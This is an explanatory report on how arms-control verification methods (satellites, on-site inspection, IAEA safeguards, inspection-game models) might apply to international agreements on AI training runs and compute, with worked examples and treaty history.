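# Monitoring and verification in arms control and digital governance, and the techniques tried on AI systems and compute

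## What verification is and why access, attribution and opacity make it hard

Verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. States developed most of its methods for weapons treaties, such as photographing missile silos from satellites and sending inspectors to measure nuclear material. Researchers and officials now ask how far those methods apply to cyber operations, online platforms and artificial intelligence (AI).

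*Verification for Outer Space Security* (2024), a background paper from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), divides verification into three phases: monitoring what the parties do, analysing the results technically, and judging whether a party complies. Monitoring means collecting information about what a party does, and verification means using that information to judge whether the party keeps a rule. The operator is the party that runs the facility, chips or model being checked. The verifier is the party that checks, which may be a rival state, an international body, a regulator or an auditor. Attribution means establishing who carried out an act and who is responsible for it. Enforcement is what the other parties do about a violation, from a protest to sanctions or withdrawal.

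Even when monitoring works, countries may disagree about whether a treaty has been violated. In the early 1980s the United States detected a large radar being built near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where a 1972 missile defence treaty did not allow early-warning radars. Nobody disputed that the radar existed, but the Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, point out that the US-Soviet treaties created no independent organisation to settle such disputes or enforce the terms. Each side judged the data for itself and took its complaints to a joint commission, so a finding of compliance was always partly a political decision.

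### The reference case: a declared training run

Suppose two states agree to declare to each other every AI training run above a certain size. In training, a developer adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, by running huge quantities of data through it. Inference comes later, when the finished model produces outputs for users. Both run on AI chips, processors built for this kind of arithmetic, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) that fill large data centres.

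Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes six FLOP per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or roughly 10^26, FLOP.

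A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a rule applies. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Under the EU's AI Act, which is in force, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission. Both rules were written for companies, and neither gave a foreign state any right to check compliance. An agreement between rivals would have to add that right, and diplomacy is still some way from such an agreement. In mid-November 2026, even a US-Chinese mechanism for warning each other of serious AI incidents was not yet operational, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

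The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives several reasons for counting compute. The most capable models need enormous amounts of it, and the hardware takes up physical space in large clusters, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. Supply is also concentrated, with one company, TSMC, manufacturing about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. But compute is only a loose proxy for danger. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call the size of a training run "sometimes a proxy for risk". They add that future agreements may also have to cover inference and the further training that developers do after the main run.

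A leading data-centre GPU of 2023 sustains roughly 4 × 10^14 operations per second during training. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 29,000 chips working for 100 days. A run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes 2,900 chips for the same period. With newer chips, both runs need fewer.

The verifier of the two-state rule would first have to know how many chips exist and which ones, because a count of the chips in known buildings cannot show that none are missing without a total to compare it with. The verifier would then have to locate the chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech method, in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and leave cameras behind, and a high-tech method, in which each chip attests to its own location. (Attestation is a chip's cryptographically signed statement about its identity or what it is running.) The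 chip answers signals from servers around the world, and the delay in its replies limits how far it can be from each server. Anyone who extracted the chip's secret signing key could fake the answers, so this method depends on tamper-proof hardware. In both versions, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips through the supply chain than search for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread a single training run over many sites.

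Knowing where chips are does not show what they are running. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would require operators to declare their workloads, and it suggests that power draw, heat and network traffic offer some clues to whether a declaration is true. Scher and Thiergart describe a method they call compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of everything its chips did, the verifier confirms as many entries as possible, and the operator then argues that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

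The fourth matter is who controls the chips. A data centre in one country can belong to a company from a second and serve a customer in a third, and the agreement has to settle which of them must make the declaration. The last matter is what the resulting model can do, which is why the run is of concern at all. A FLOP count does not measure this. Another state could test the model, but it would need assurance that the model it tests is the one the declared run produced.

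In a hypothetical case, a verifier's monitoring shows a data centre with 100,000 chips drawing close to full power for 60 days, with no declaration on file. On the assumptions above, those chips could have performed about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The operator says that they were serving customers, which is inference and needs no declaration. Verification means deciding whether to believe the operator. If the verifier does not, it still has to establish whether the government ordered the run, a domestic company hid it from the government, or a foreign tenant was responsible, which is attribution. Enforcement starts only then, perhaps with a demand for an explanation and, if that fails, new export controls or an end to the verifier's own declarations.

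### Three problems

The access problem is getting close enough to collect the evidence. A satellite can photograph the roof of a missile plant and the railway wagons outside, but not the assembly line. Satellites and other sensors that a state operates from outside the other's territory are called national technical means, and treaties that need more add on-site inspection. Similarly, a data centre's power lines and cooling equipment are visible from outside, but its workloads are not. The building also holds customers' data, trade secrets and possibly military work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that even basic facts such as a facility's location or computing capacity could reveal other strategic information, which is one reason rivals refuse access. The usual compromise is managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets.

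Attribution is hard because even plentiful evidence may not identify who was responsible. After the 2018 nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury, England, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons confirmed which chemical the attackers had used. It did not name the state behind them in its report, and Britain built its case against Russia on other evidence. Computer network intrusions pose the same problem. Investigators can often trace the traffic to a server, but the server's owner may be another victim, and the attacker may be a soldier, a contractor or a criminal whom a government chooses to leave alone.

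A system is opaque when an outsider cannot tell its purpose, contents or future behaviour from what they can observe. Access helps less with opacity than with other verification problems. An inspector standing next to a fermenter, the steel tank in which microbes multiply, can learn its volume and current contents, but the same tank can make a vaccine this month and a weapon the next. This is called dual use. A GPU cluster is unusually dual-use, since training a model to read medical scans and training one to pick out military targets involve much the same arithmetic on the same machines.

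Finished models are opaque in a way that a fermenter is not. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, even developers cannot directly verify many properties of their own frontier models, and current techniques for studying a model's inner workings are too weak to prove anything reliably to another party. A verifier with a complete copy of a model could still be unable to predict how it will behave in untested circumstances.

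Which problem is hardest depends on the rule being verified. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) considered a different rule from the one about training runs. It concerns whether a weapon such as a drone contains AI, and which of its functions that AI could command. They propose inspecting software only in the subsystems that AI must not control, such as those that release weapons, so that the operator can keep everything else closed. In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi reached an understanding that humans should always take part in consequential military decisions involving AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained publicly how anyone would monitor compliance. It is hard to think of an outside observation that would reveal whether a person made a decision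 or merely approved one made by AI.

### What to catch, how surely, how soon

No regime detects every violation. UNIDIR's paper traces wide acceptance of this to a special session of the UN General Assembly in 1978. The session helped establish that a regime should aim to catch violations early enough for the other parties to act, and to deter the rest. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons, says in its glossary of safeguards terms that absolute assurance is not possible. Hunger (2016), writing about biological weapons, where opacity is severe, describes the goal as moving "from little towards more confidence" in a growing number of states. *Verification*, a Cold War study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), complained of exaggeration by both enthusiasts, who claimed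 that satellites could read car licence plates from 200 kilometres up, and alarmists, who offered bizarre evasion scenarios that would defeat any monitoring device.

If some violations will go undetected, the parties have to decide which ones they can tolerate. Podvig and Woolf recount that American and Soviet negotiators settled on a verbal standard, the detection of "militarily significant" violations in time to respond. The nuclear inspectors wanted a numerical standard. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes how an IAEA advisory group identified four quantities that needed a value and proposed estimates in 1977: the amount of material that matters, the time allowed for detection, the probability of detection, and the probability of a false alarm, meaning a warning of a violation when the operator was complying.

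The amount comes first because the other three depend on it. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The equivalent in the training-run rule is the threshold, and lowering it means a verifier must account for more of an operator's chip-hours. An operator with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year. A hidden run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 8% of them, so on the assumptions above a verifier could rule out such a run by accounting for 93%. At 10^25 FLOP, the verifier would have to account for more than 99%.

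The probability of detection depends on how many checks there are and how good each one is. A single check can be quite weak. The IAEA's glossary gives the example of an inspection that would find a gross defect in fresh reactor fuel half the time. Four independent checks of that quality would catch the defect with a probability of 1 − 0.5^4, or about 94%. This calculation holds only if the checks are independent, because an operator who has found one trick that defeats all four faces no real risk of detection.

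How quickly inspectors must detect a violation depends on what the violator can do in the meantime. The IAEA estimates that plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form can be made into finished weapon components in 7 to 10 days, and plutonium in spent reactor fuel in one to three months. Its official goal is to detect the loss of such metal within one month. A presentation from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) gives these figures along with the conclusion of the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a critic of the IAEA's standards, that timely detection of such a loss is impossible. Inspections under a training-run rule could easily be too slow as well. With 290,000 of the chips assumed above, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 10 days, so an inspector who comes every three months would usually arrive after the model was finished. Unlike plutonium, the model can also be copied by its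 owner.

Verifiers face a trade-off between detecting violations and avoiding false alarms. A verifier who treats every odd power reading as suspicious will miss fewer violations but accuse more innocent operators, and where violations are rare, most of the alarms may be false. Consultation procedures reduce the harm from false alarms by letting the operator explain before anyone makes an accusation, but they take time that the verifier may not have.

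### From a laboratory result to a rival state

The different types of evidence on whether verification can meet such standards are hard to compare. Formal models show when a rival would have reason to accept inspection, given assumptions about what each side stands to lose. The record of treaties and digital rules shows what states and companies tolerate in practice. Investigations of attacks and chip smuggling involve real opponents who were trying to avoid detection. The evidence on AI itself is mostly newer and more technical, and consists of laboratory measurements of chips, cryptographic and computational checks, tests of models, and expert designs that nobody has built.

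Laboratory results are the easiest of these to overinterpret. An experimenter chooses the chips, the workloads and the disguises, and knows the right answer to every trial. A state that wanted to cheat would control the building and the staff, could study the published method, and would need only one approach that its designers had not considered. Scher and Thiergart, who assume such an opponent, think that classifying a chip's work from outside signs such as power consumption is "likely difficult", though perhaps feasible with temporary access to the operator's code. They judge that the vast majority of the methods they survey need years of research before anyone could use them. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), whose writers include Chinese and Western researchers, also finds that some mechanisms are more mature than others and calls for more testing.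 The most ambitious option is verification built into the chips themselves and strong enough for use between states. Expert estimates reported by the UN Scientific Advisory Board range from two years and tens of millions of dollars, for production at scale, to total impossibility.

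## What formal models say about why rivals refuse inspection

A working verification method is useless if the operator refuses to allow it. Political scientists and economists study such refusals with mathematical models, in which they assign each party a payoff for every outcome and work out what it would do if it always chose the option with the highest expected payoff. The models can show when an agreement is possible and which changes make it harder to reach, but not how large those effects are in reality, because researchers assume the payoffs rather than measure them.

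### The inspection game

The simplest model has one operator and one verifier. An operator that complies gains and loses nothing. One that cheats unseen gains g, and one that the verifier catches loses L. The verifier inspects with probability p, and an inspection finds an existing violation with probability d, so the chance of catching a cheat is pd. The expected payoff of cheating is (1 − pd)g − pdL. This falls below zero, and the operator does better to comply, when

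pd > g/(g + L)

With g = 1 and L = 4, the right-hand side is one fifth. If each inspection finds half of all violations (d = 0.5), the verifier must inspect more than 40% of the time.

The verifier must inspect more often as the prize g grows. At g = 2 it must inspect more than two thirds of the time. At g = 4 the threshold for pd is one half, and an inspector who misses half of all violations cannot exceed it even by inspecting every time. From that point, the parties need better inspections or a heavier penalty. In a race that may give the winner a lasting lead, g is very large. If g is 100 and L is still 4, the verifier has to catch more than 96% of violations. For a one-in-five chance of being caught to be sufficient again, L would have to rise to 400. But the penalty may shrink as the prize grows, because a state that has already won a decisive lead has less to fear from exposure.

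False alarms increase the inspections needed and penalize honest operators. Suppose that one inspection in ten wrongly reports a violation and that the operator then incurs the full penalty of 4. With g back at 1, the verifier must inspect about 48% of the time instead of 40%, because false alarms make honesty less rewarding. An honest operator then loses an average of 0.19 per round, almost a fifth of the gain from successful cheating.

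The calculation also assumes that the verifier sets its inspection rate in advance and keeps to it. Suppose instead that it decides each time whether to inspect, that an inspection costs it 1, and that catching a violation is worth 20. Since half of inspections miss violations, inspecting is worthwhile only if the verifier thinks the probability of cheating is above 10%. Once deterrence made it confident that the operator was complying, the verifier would stop inspecting, and the operator could then cheat safely. A treaty that fixes a yearly number of inspections avoids this problem.

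### Why a state that complies may still refuse

If there are no false alarms, an honest operator in this game loses nothing by admitting inspectors and should accept as many as the verifier wants, but real states seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain the refusals by adding the possibility that what inspectors learn can also help the verifier in a war or an arms race.

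In their model the two states bargain over a dispute, round after round. In each round the verifier either makes an offer or takes a costly action, such as an attack or an arms build-up of its own. The operator chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, and then whether to try to arm in secret. An attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If the operator has tried, the verifier receives a warning with probability τ, which is higher when the operator is open. Success is visible at once. Without a deal the operator arms, and the verifier may respond with weapons or war. Both could save those costs by agreeing, but the operator will keep an agreement only if

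δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is the value that the deal saves, which the verifier can use to reward compliance. G is what the operator would gain from being newly armed, compared with being caught and punished, and δ discounts the future. The left-hand side is the reward that the operator would forfeit by cheating, multiplied by the chance of exposure, and the right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The condition therefore sets a minimum level of transparency, which is higher for weapons that are quick to build or have a large effect. If satellites and spies already provide that level, the states can make a deal without inspections.

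If they do not, the operator has to grant access, and there is a maximum as well as a minimum to how much. The more the verifier sees, the better it would do in a conflict, until at some level of access it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. The operator foresees this and refuses to grant that much. A deal with inspections is possible only if the minimum access needed for assurance is below the maximum the operator can safely grant. If assurance requires access that catches 60% of attempts, and the operator cannot safely grant access that catches more than 40%, no deal is possible, even though both states would prefer one to an arms race.

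In Coe and Vaynman's model, states can always reach a deal if inspection reveals nothing of military use, however tempting it is to cheat. They can make monitoring as close to perfect as they need, and a state caught cheating immediately is no better off than in an open arms race. Fear of cheating therefore cannot by itself explain why arms control fails. The obstacle is the harm that sufficient monitoring would do to the inspected state's security. Coe and Vaynman expect this harm to be greatest where the restricted activity shares a site with other secrets, and where the government is closed and its armed forces run the facilities. By that reasoning, a data centre with only commercial customers should be easier to open to inspection than one that also does intelligence work.

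### The historical cases

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three periods. The first is Iraq between the Gulf War of 1991 and the American invasion of 2003. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to fear for Saddam Hussein's survival. The United States was helping his domestic opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors needed to see his palaces and the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes and guarded him. Almost all the obstruction occurred at such sites, and in captured recordings officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Senior officials in Washington took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

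Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so rivals could monitor them through spies and newspapers. Civilian aircraft could quickly be converted to military use and conscripts quickly mobilized, so limits on air forces and armies would have required inspectors. Britain resisted inspections, partly because they would have revealed how far its stocks of war material had run down. France might then have stopped trusting the British guarantee against a German attack.

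Cold War talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in the 1970s, once satellites were good enough to do the monitoring. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles still needed inspections, because those missiles were mobile. The United States first proposed access to almost any missile site at any time, then decided it could not accept such inspections itself. It later proposed access to a single production facility, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Both sides came to see the risk of inspection as mild, and they signed.

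These cases include both agreements and failures, which a test of the theory needs. But Coe and Vaynman judge how severe the trade-off was mainly from what officials said and wrote, and officials who dislike an agreement have good reason to cite security concerns. In the 1987 case, Soviet leaders changed their minds partly because they concluded that their generals were hiding incompetence. The claim that fuller inspections would have averted the Iraq War is harder to support, since the American government was trying to overthrow Saddam as well as disarm him. Coe and Vaynman also calculate that the arms races in their cases account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much an agreement could have saved.

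In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by leadership changes or social unrest can lead adversaries to reach an agreement. States that had relied on informal understandings then hedge with lightly monitored agreements, while states that had expected deception take a calculated risk on agreements with intensive verification.

In principle, an international inspectorate could remove the trade-off by reporting only whether a state was complying. Both sides would have to trust it to report violations and to keep everything else secret from their adversary. The infiltration of the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq is the obvious reason for doubt.

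### Which technologies make the trade-off severe

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) classify 24 military technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on the technology's appearance, how separately its military and civilian versions develop, how armed forces deploy it, and how fast an owner can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Verifiers need more access when distinguishability is low, and that access does more damage when integration is high, because inspectors also see other systems that share the technology or the building.

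| Technology | Distinguishable? | Integration | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles, from the 1970s | Yes | Low | Numerical limits, at first without inspections |
| Production of nuclear material | No | Low | Intrusive inspections |
| Warships | Yes | High | Limits that intelligence services monitored |
| Biotechnology, from 1953 | No | High | A ban with major verification problems |
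| Cyber weapons | No | High | No arms control agreement |

Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone" for arms control. A technology can move into this zone, as satellites did. Early satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could tell scientific ones from weapons, so the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 had no verification provisions. By the 1970s, the same spacecraft could repair or sabotage a satellite, and commercial services were spreading. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons then failed.

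Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone as well, because the signs of its purpose are in the software and many other systems will depend on it. But their data exclude components such as microprocessors, and so leave out AI compute. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) places compute somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. A large cluster is conspicuous, but it may serve commercial, intelligence and military users at once, which by Vaynman and Volpe's definitions means low distinguishability and high integration.

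A rule that covers every training run above a threshold avoids part of the difficulty, because the verifier no longer needs to tell a military run from a civilian one. Coe and Vaynman make a similar point about the 1930s, when the powers could have made cheating easier to spot by banning all motor vehicles, though this would have severely disrupted civilian life. Requiring a declaration is much less disruptive than a ban. The verifier would still have to tell a large training run from inference or from several small runs, and an inspector in the building might still see the other work done there.

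Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI face "insurmountable challenges", but their evidence can't establish this because they place only five technologies in the dead zone, score each property only as high or low, and set aside other influences such as the balance of power. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, regard a total ban on military AI as unworkable but think narrower limits might be feasible under the right conditions. They list restrictions on computing hardware as one possible way to verify such limits. Vaynman and Volpe themselves suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess, but other parties could then respond only after the damage was done.

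### When detection has a deadline

The basic inspection game treats catching a cheat late as being as good as catching it early, but in an AI race the other side needs time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have agreed to pause the development of more capable AI. The follower is six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader, which slows as the gap closes. If the leader pauses while the follower secretly continues, the follower catches up in 12 months.

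Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and compute doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more compute and catches up sooner, even though the gap between the two countries' AI has not changed. If the lagging country complies for a year before starting its programme, it catches up in 8.6 months. If it complies for two years, it catches up in 5.7 months. The leader has to discover the programme and restart its own within that time.

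Gan's condition for deterrence is that of an inspection game with a deadline. In his example, each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race, and a country that advances unanswered gets 3.2. Undetected cheating therefore gains a country 0.7 (g), while being caught loses it 1.5 (L) because the other side resumes racing. To deter cheating, the chance of detection must be at least g/(g + L), which is 0.7/2.2, or 32%. If monitoring would produce an average of m findings a month against a secret programme, the chance of at least one finding in a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). This reaches 32% when mw is 0.383, so halving the window doubles the required rate of findings.

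Monitoring also costs money. Gan sets the cost to each country at 27m, where m is the number of findings a month, and assumes that neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. This limits m to about 0.056. At that rate, the shortest window the countries can afford to police is 0.383/0.056, or 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below this at month 18.9, and from then on at least one country does better by racing than by paying for enough monitoring. Even before then, a secret programme would escape discovery about 68% of the time under the minimum monitoring that deters it. It is deterred only because the risk of discovery is high enough to make it not worthwhile.

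| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
| Both sides also verify equal safety research | 25.5 |

Gan's finding that the window shrinks during a pause is more robust than his estimate of the deadline. When he makes the two countries more alike, or varies their stakes in a race, every window that is open at the start of the pause is shorter two years later. The deadline ranges from "never" to almost three years, depending on payoffs and monitoring costs that Gan describes as illustrative. His figures for the follower's lag and catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.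 He also assumes that every finding is true and public, and that being overtaken during the pause is a decisive loss, although in his simulation a leader that restarts on schedule still reaches the final milestone first.

These results depend on compute growing during the pause. If the agreement also stopped the installation of chips, the catch-up time in Gan's equations would stay constant. The results also depend on how dangerous a race would be. Gan's main example uses milder risks of catastrophe than the scenario behind his other figures. With the scenario's risks, a leader that discovered cheating early in the pause would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. Cooperation then works only from month 6.1, when safety research has made a race more survivable, to month 10.4. Gan also leaves out the harm to security that Coe and Vaynman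 describe. Including it would reduce how much monitoring each country would accept and so bring the deadline forward, by an amount that nobody can yet estimate.

### Whether better monitoring can shrink the room for agreement

Gan treats cheaper monitoring as a way to make agreements last, but Daley argues that more powerful monitoring can have the opposite effect. His example is a US-China rule on training runs. He assumes that both countries want warning of what the other is doing, which would not be true of a leading country that expected a decisive and lasting advantage. The analysis that detects an undeclared run can also extract secrets from data that looks harmless. Repeated summary reports on chip use may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and outages may show how reliable a country's computing base is. A verifier can combine these reports with satellite images, hiring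 records and publications, or store them until it has better tools.

The operator therefore assumes the worst and hands over less. This leaves the verifier with more doubt, so it asks for more access, and domestic opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand a stricter standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which makes the operator worry more about spying. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can reduce the range of agreements both sides would accept.

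Coe and Vaynman's model helps show when better data analysis would prevent an agreement. Suppose the verifier needs 40 units of data for assurance and the operator can safely release 60. Better analysis lowers both numbers, since each unit now reveals more about compliance and more about everything else. If they fall to 30 and 50, the room for agreement is unchanged, but if they fall to 30 and 25, the verifier needs more than the operator can safely release. Daley gives reasons to fear the second outcome but no measurements. Better satellites are a historical counterexample, since they made missile limits possible in the 1970s. But those satellites let each side see more without the other's cooperation, while Daley is concerned with better analysis of data that the operator chooses to hand over.

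His main remedy is "filterability", meaning that the verifier can learn whether the operator is complying without learning related secrets, and that the operator can check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. The factory sensor of the 1987 missile talks is a modest precedent. It was meant to settle one physical question at one site, and the United States accepted that some violations might go undetected. Verifying a rule on training runs requires more. If a data centre released only a weekly statement of whether a run above the threshold was in progress, after a year a rival would know when every large run had started and how long it had lasted. No filter could remove that information, because the verifier needs it to check compliance.

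Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that demonstrates a way to measure and reduce leakage in six bounded verification tasks. He does not think it establishes filterability for a whole regime facing a hostile state. That is a large step from bounded tasks because the danger he describes comes from an adversary that asks repeatedly and combines the answers with other sources. He wants designers to test for this danger, and he calls it conjecture whether monitoring of frontier compute could pass. Cryptographic checks can limit what a single exchange reveals, under stated assumptions, but they cannot limit what intelligence agencies learn elsewhere.

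Filtering also leaves the political half of the loop in place. Governments would still have to decide how much doubt to accept. Washington and Moscow failed to do this in 1963, when they argued over the number of inspections for a nuclear test ban. Daley proposes joint testing before negotiating positions harden, with agreed assumptions about the cheat, disclosed funding and independent replication, so that demands for more access must rest on tested evidence. He expects such measures to slow the loop but not stop it.

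## What the record of arms control treaties shows

Governments have been inspecting one another's weapons and nuclear plants since the late 1950s. Their experience gives some idea of how much access states will grant and how often cheating goes undetected.

| Arrangement | What verifiers checked | Access | What came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I agreements, 1972 | Missile launchers and missile defences | Satellites and other national technical means | The Krasnoyarsk radar |
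| INF Treaty, 1987 | Absence of intermediate-range missiles | Inspections, with residents at factory gates | A banned Russian missile, according to the United States |
| New START, 2010 | Deployed warheads, missiles and bombers | Data exchange and 18 inspections a year | Russia's refusal of inspections |
| IAEA safeguards before 1991 | Nuclear material at declared sites | Regular visits to those sites | Iraq's secret programme, after a war |
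| IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol, 1997 | Undeclared nuclear work as well | Short-notice visits almost anywhere | Undeclared activities in Iran |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Weapons stocks and chemical plants | Routine visits, and challenge inspections that nobody has requested | Gaps in Syria's declaration |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1975 | Nothing | None | A large Soviet programme, through defectors |

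### Two rivals checking each other

In the SALT I talks on long-range missiles, the Soviet Union rejected inspections because it feared spying. The 1972 agreements authorised monitoring only by national technical means, such as satellites (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). The negotiators therefore limited things a satellite could count, such as missile silos. They did not limit warheads, and over the following decade both sides legally put more of them on each missile.

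Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them, which rules out jamming a satellite or throwing netting over a mobile missile. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team in the New START talks, recalled that this was one of the earliest and easiest points to settle. The two sides gave up little by agreeing to it, since the satellites were already overhead.

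The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites alone could not verify compliance, because a factory at Votkinsk in Russia that had assembled the banned SS-20 went on making a permitted long-range missile with a similar first stage. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside the factory for 13 years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

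The inspectors stayed outside the factory. Anything large enough to hold a banned missile had to leave through one of a few gates, with advance notice, and sensors along the fence guarded against other exits. Baker explains that inspectors at the gate measured or weighed the object and, when necessary, X-rayed it. A similar perimeter around a data centre could stop anyone from moving chips out unnoticed, but the owner of a finished model could still send it out over a cable.

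The INF Treaty's resident inspectors left Votkinsk in 2001. Russia began flight tests of a new cruise missile later that decade, and in 2014 the United States accused it of breaking the treaty. American intelligence had found the missile without inspectors. Russia denied that the missile's range was prohibited, the two sides never agreed on how to settle the dispute, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

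The negotiators dropped resident inspectors from New START, signed in 2010, reportedly because they were expensive and not very useful. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers. It declared how many it had at each base, updated the figures as weapons moved, and accepted up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors picked a missile and counted the warheads on it, which were covered to hide their design. So few inspections could be worthwhile because the declarations were detailed. If Russia had declared only a national total, American inspectors would have had to visit many bases to disprove it. Because Russia declared a figure for every base, a wrong count at one base was enough to show that its declaration was false.

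Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), the US State Department reported in January 2023 that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing to reschedule inspections or attend meetings of the joint commission. A month later President Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, and in June the United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas. Both governments said they were still keeping to the limits. For the treaty's last three years, each had only its own intelligence to check whether the other was complying.

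New START expired on 5 February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if Washington did the same. The Trump administration wanted a treaty that included China, but China refused. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quoted Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, as saying that even a legal extension would not have benefited the United States. In late September the Kremlin complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks after meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, but *'No winners in nuclear war'* (Hilotin, 2026) reported no timetable for it.

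New START's counting methods worked for as long as both sides allowed them. They stopped because of the COVID-19 pandemic and then the war in Ukraine. If two states agreed to inspect each other's data centres, those inspections could also be stopped by events unrelated to the agreement.

### Inspectors from an international agency

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires states without nuclear weapons to declare their nuclear material and let the IAEA check it. Inspectors compare a plant's accounts with what they can count, weigh and sample, and leave seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. The agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. In 2022 it spent about $150 million on verification, or roughly $50,000 per activity.

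No state has tried to divert enough material for a bomb from a site under these safeguards, according to Baker. Governments that wanted a bomb worked in places the safeguards did not cover. Before 1991 the agency inspected Iraq's declared reactors while Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium in buildings and plants that Iraq had not declared. The inspectors had no practical way to look for these places. They learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them access to the whole country.

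The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that each state can choose to accept. It requires a state to report activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuges. It also lets inspectors visit a very wide range of places at 24 hours' notice and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium. If a state says it cannot provide access to a location, it must try to satisfy the inspectors in some other way, for instance at a neighbouring site.

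The IAEA still has no comprehensive method of its own for finding secret plants. Baker concludes that it depends on national intelligence services for tips that it can investigate. Those services also need the inspectors, because a rival's intelligence claims convince few governments until neutral inspectors confirm them. An exile opposition group publicly exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and inspectors followed. Declarations also help, because a false one may contradict other records. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. The agency concluded that Syria had very likely been building a secret reactor.

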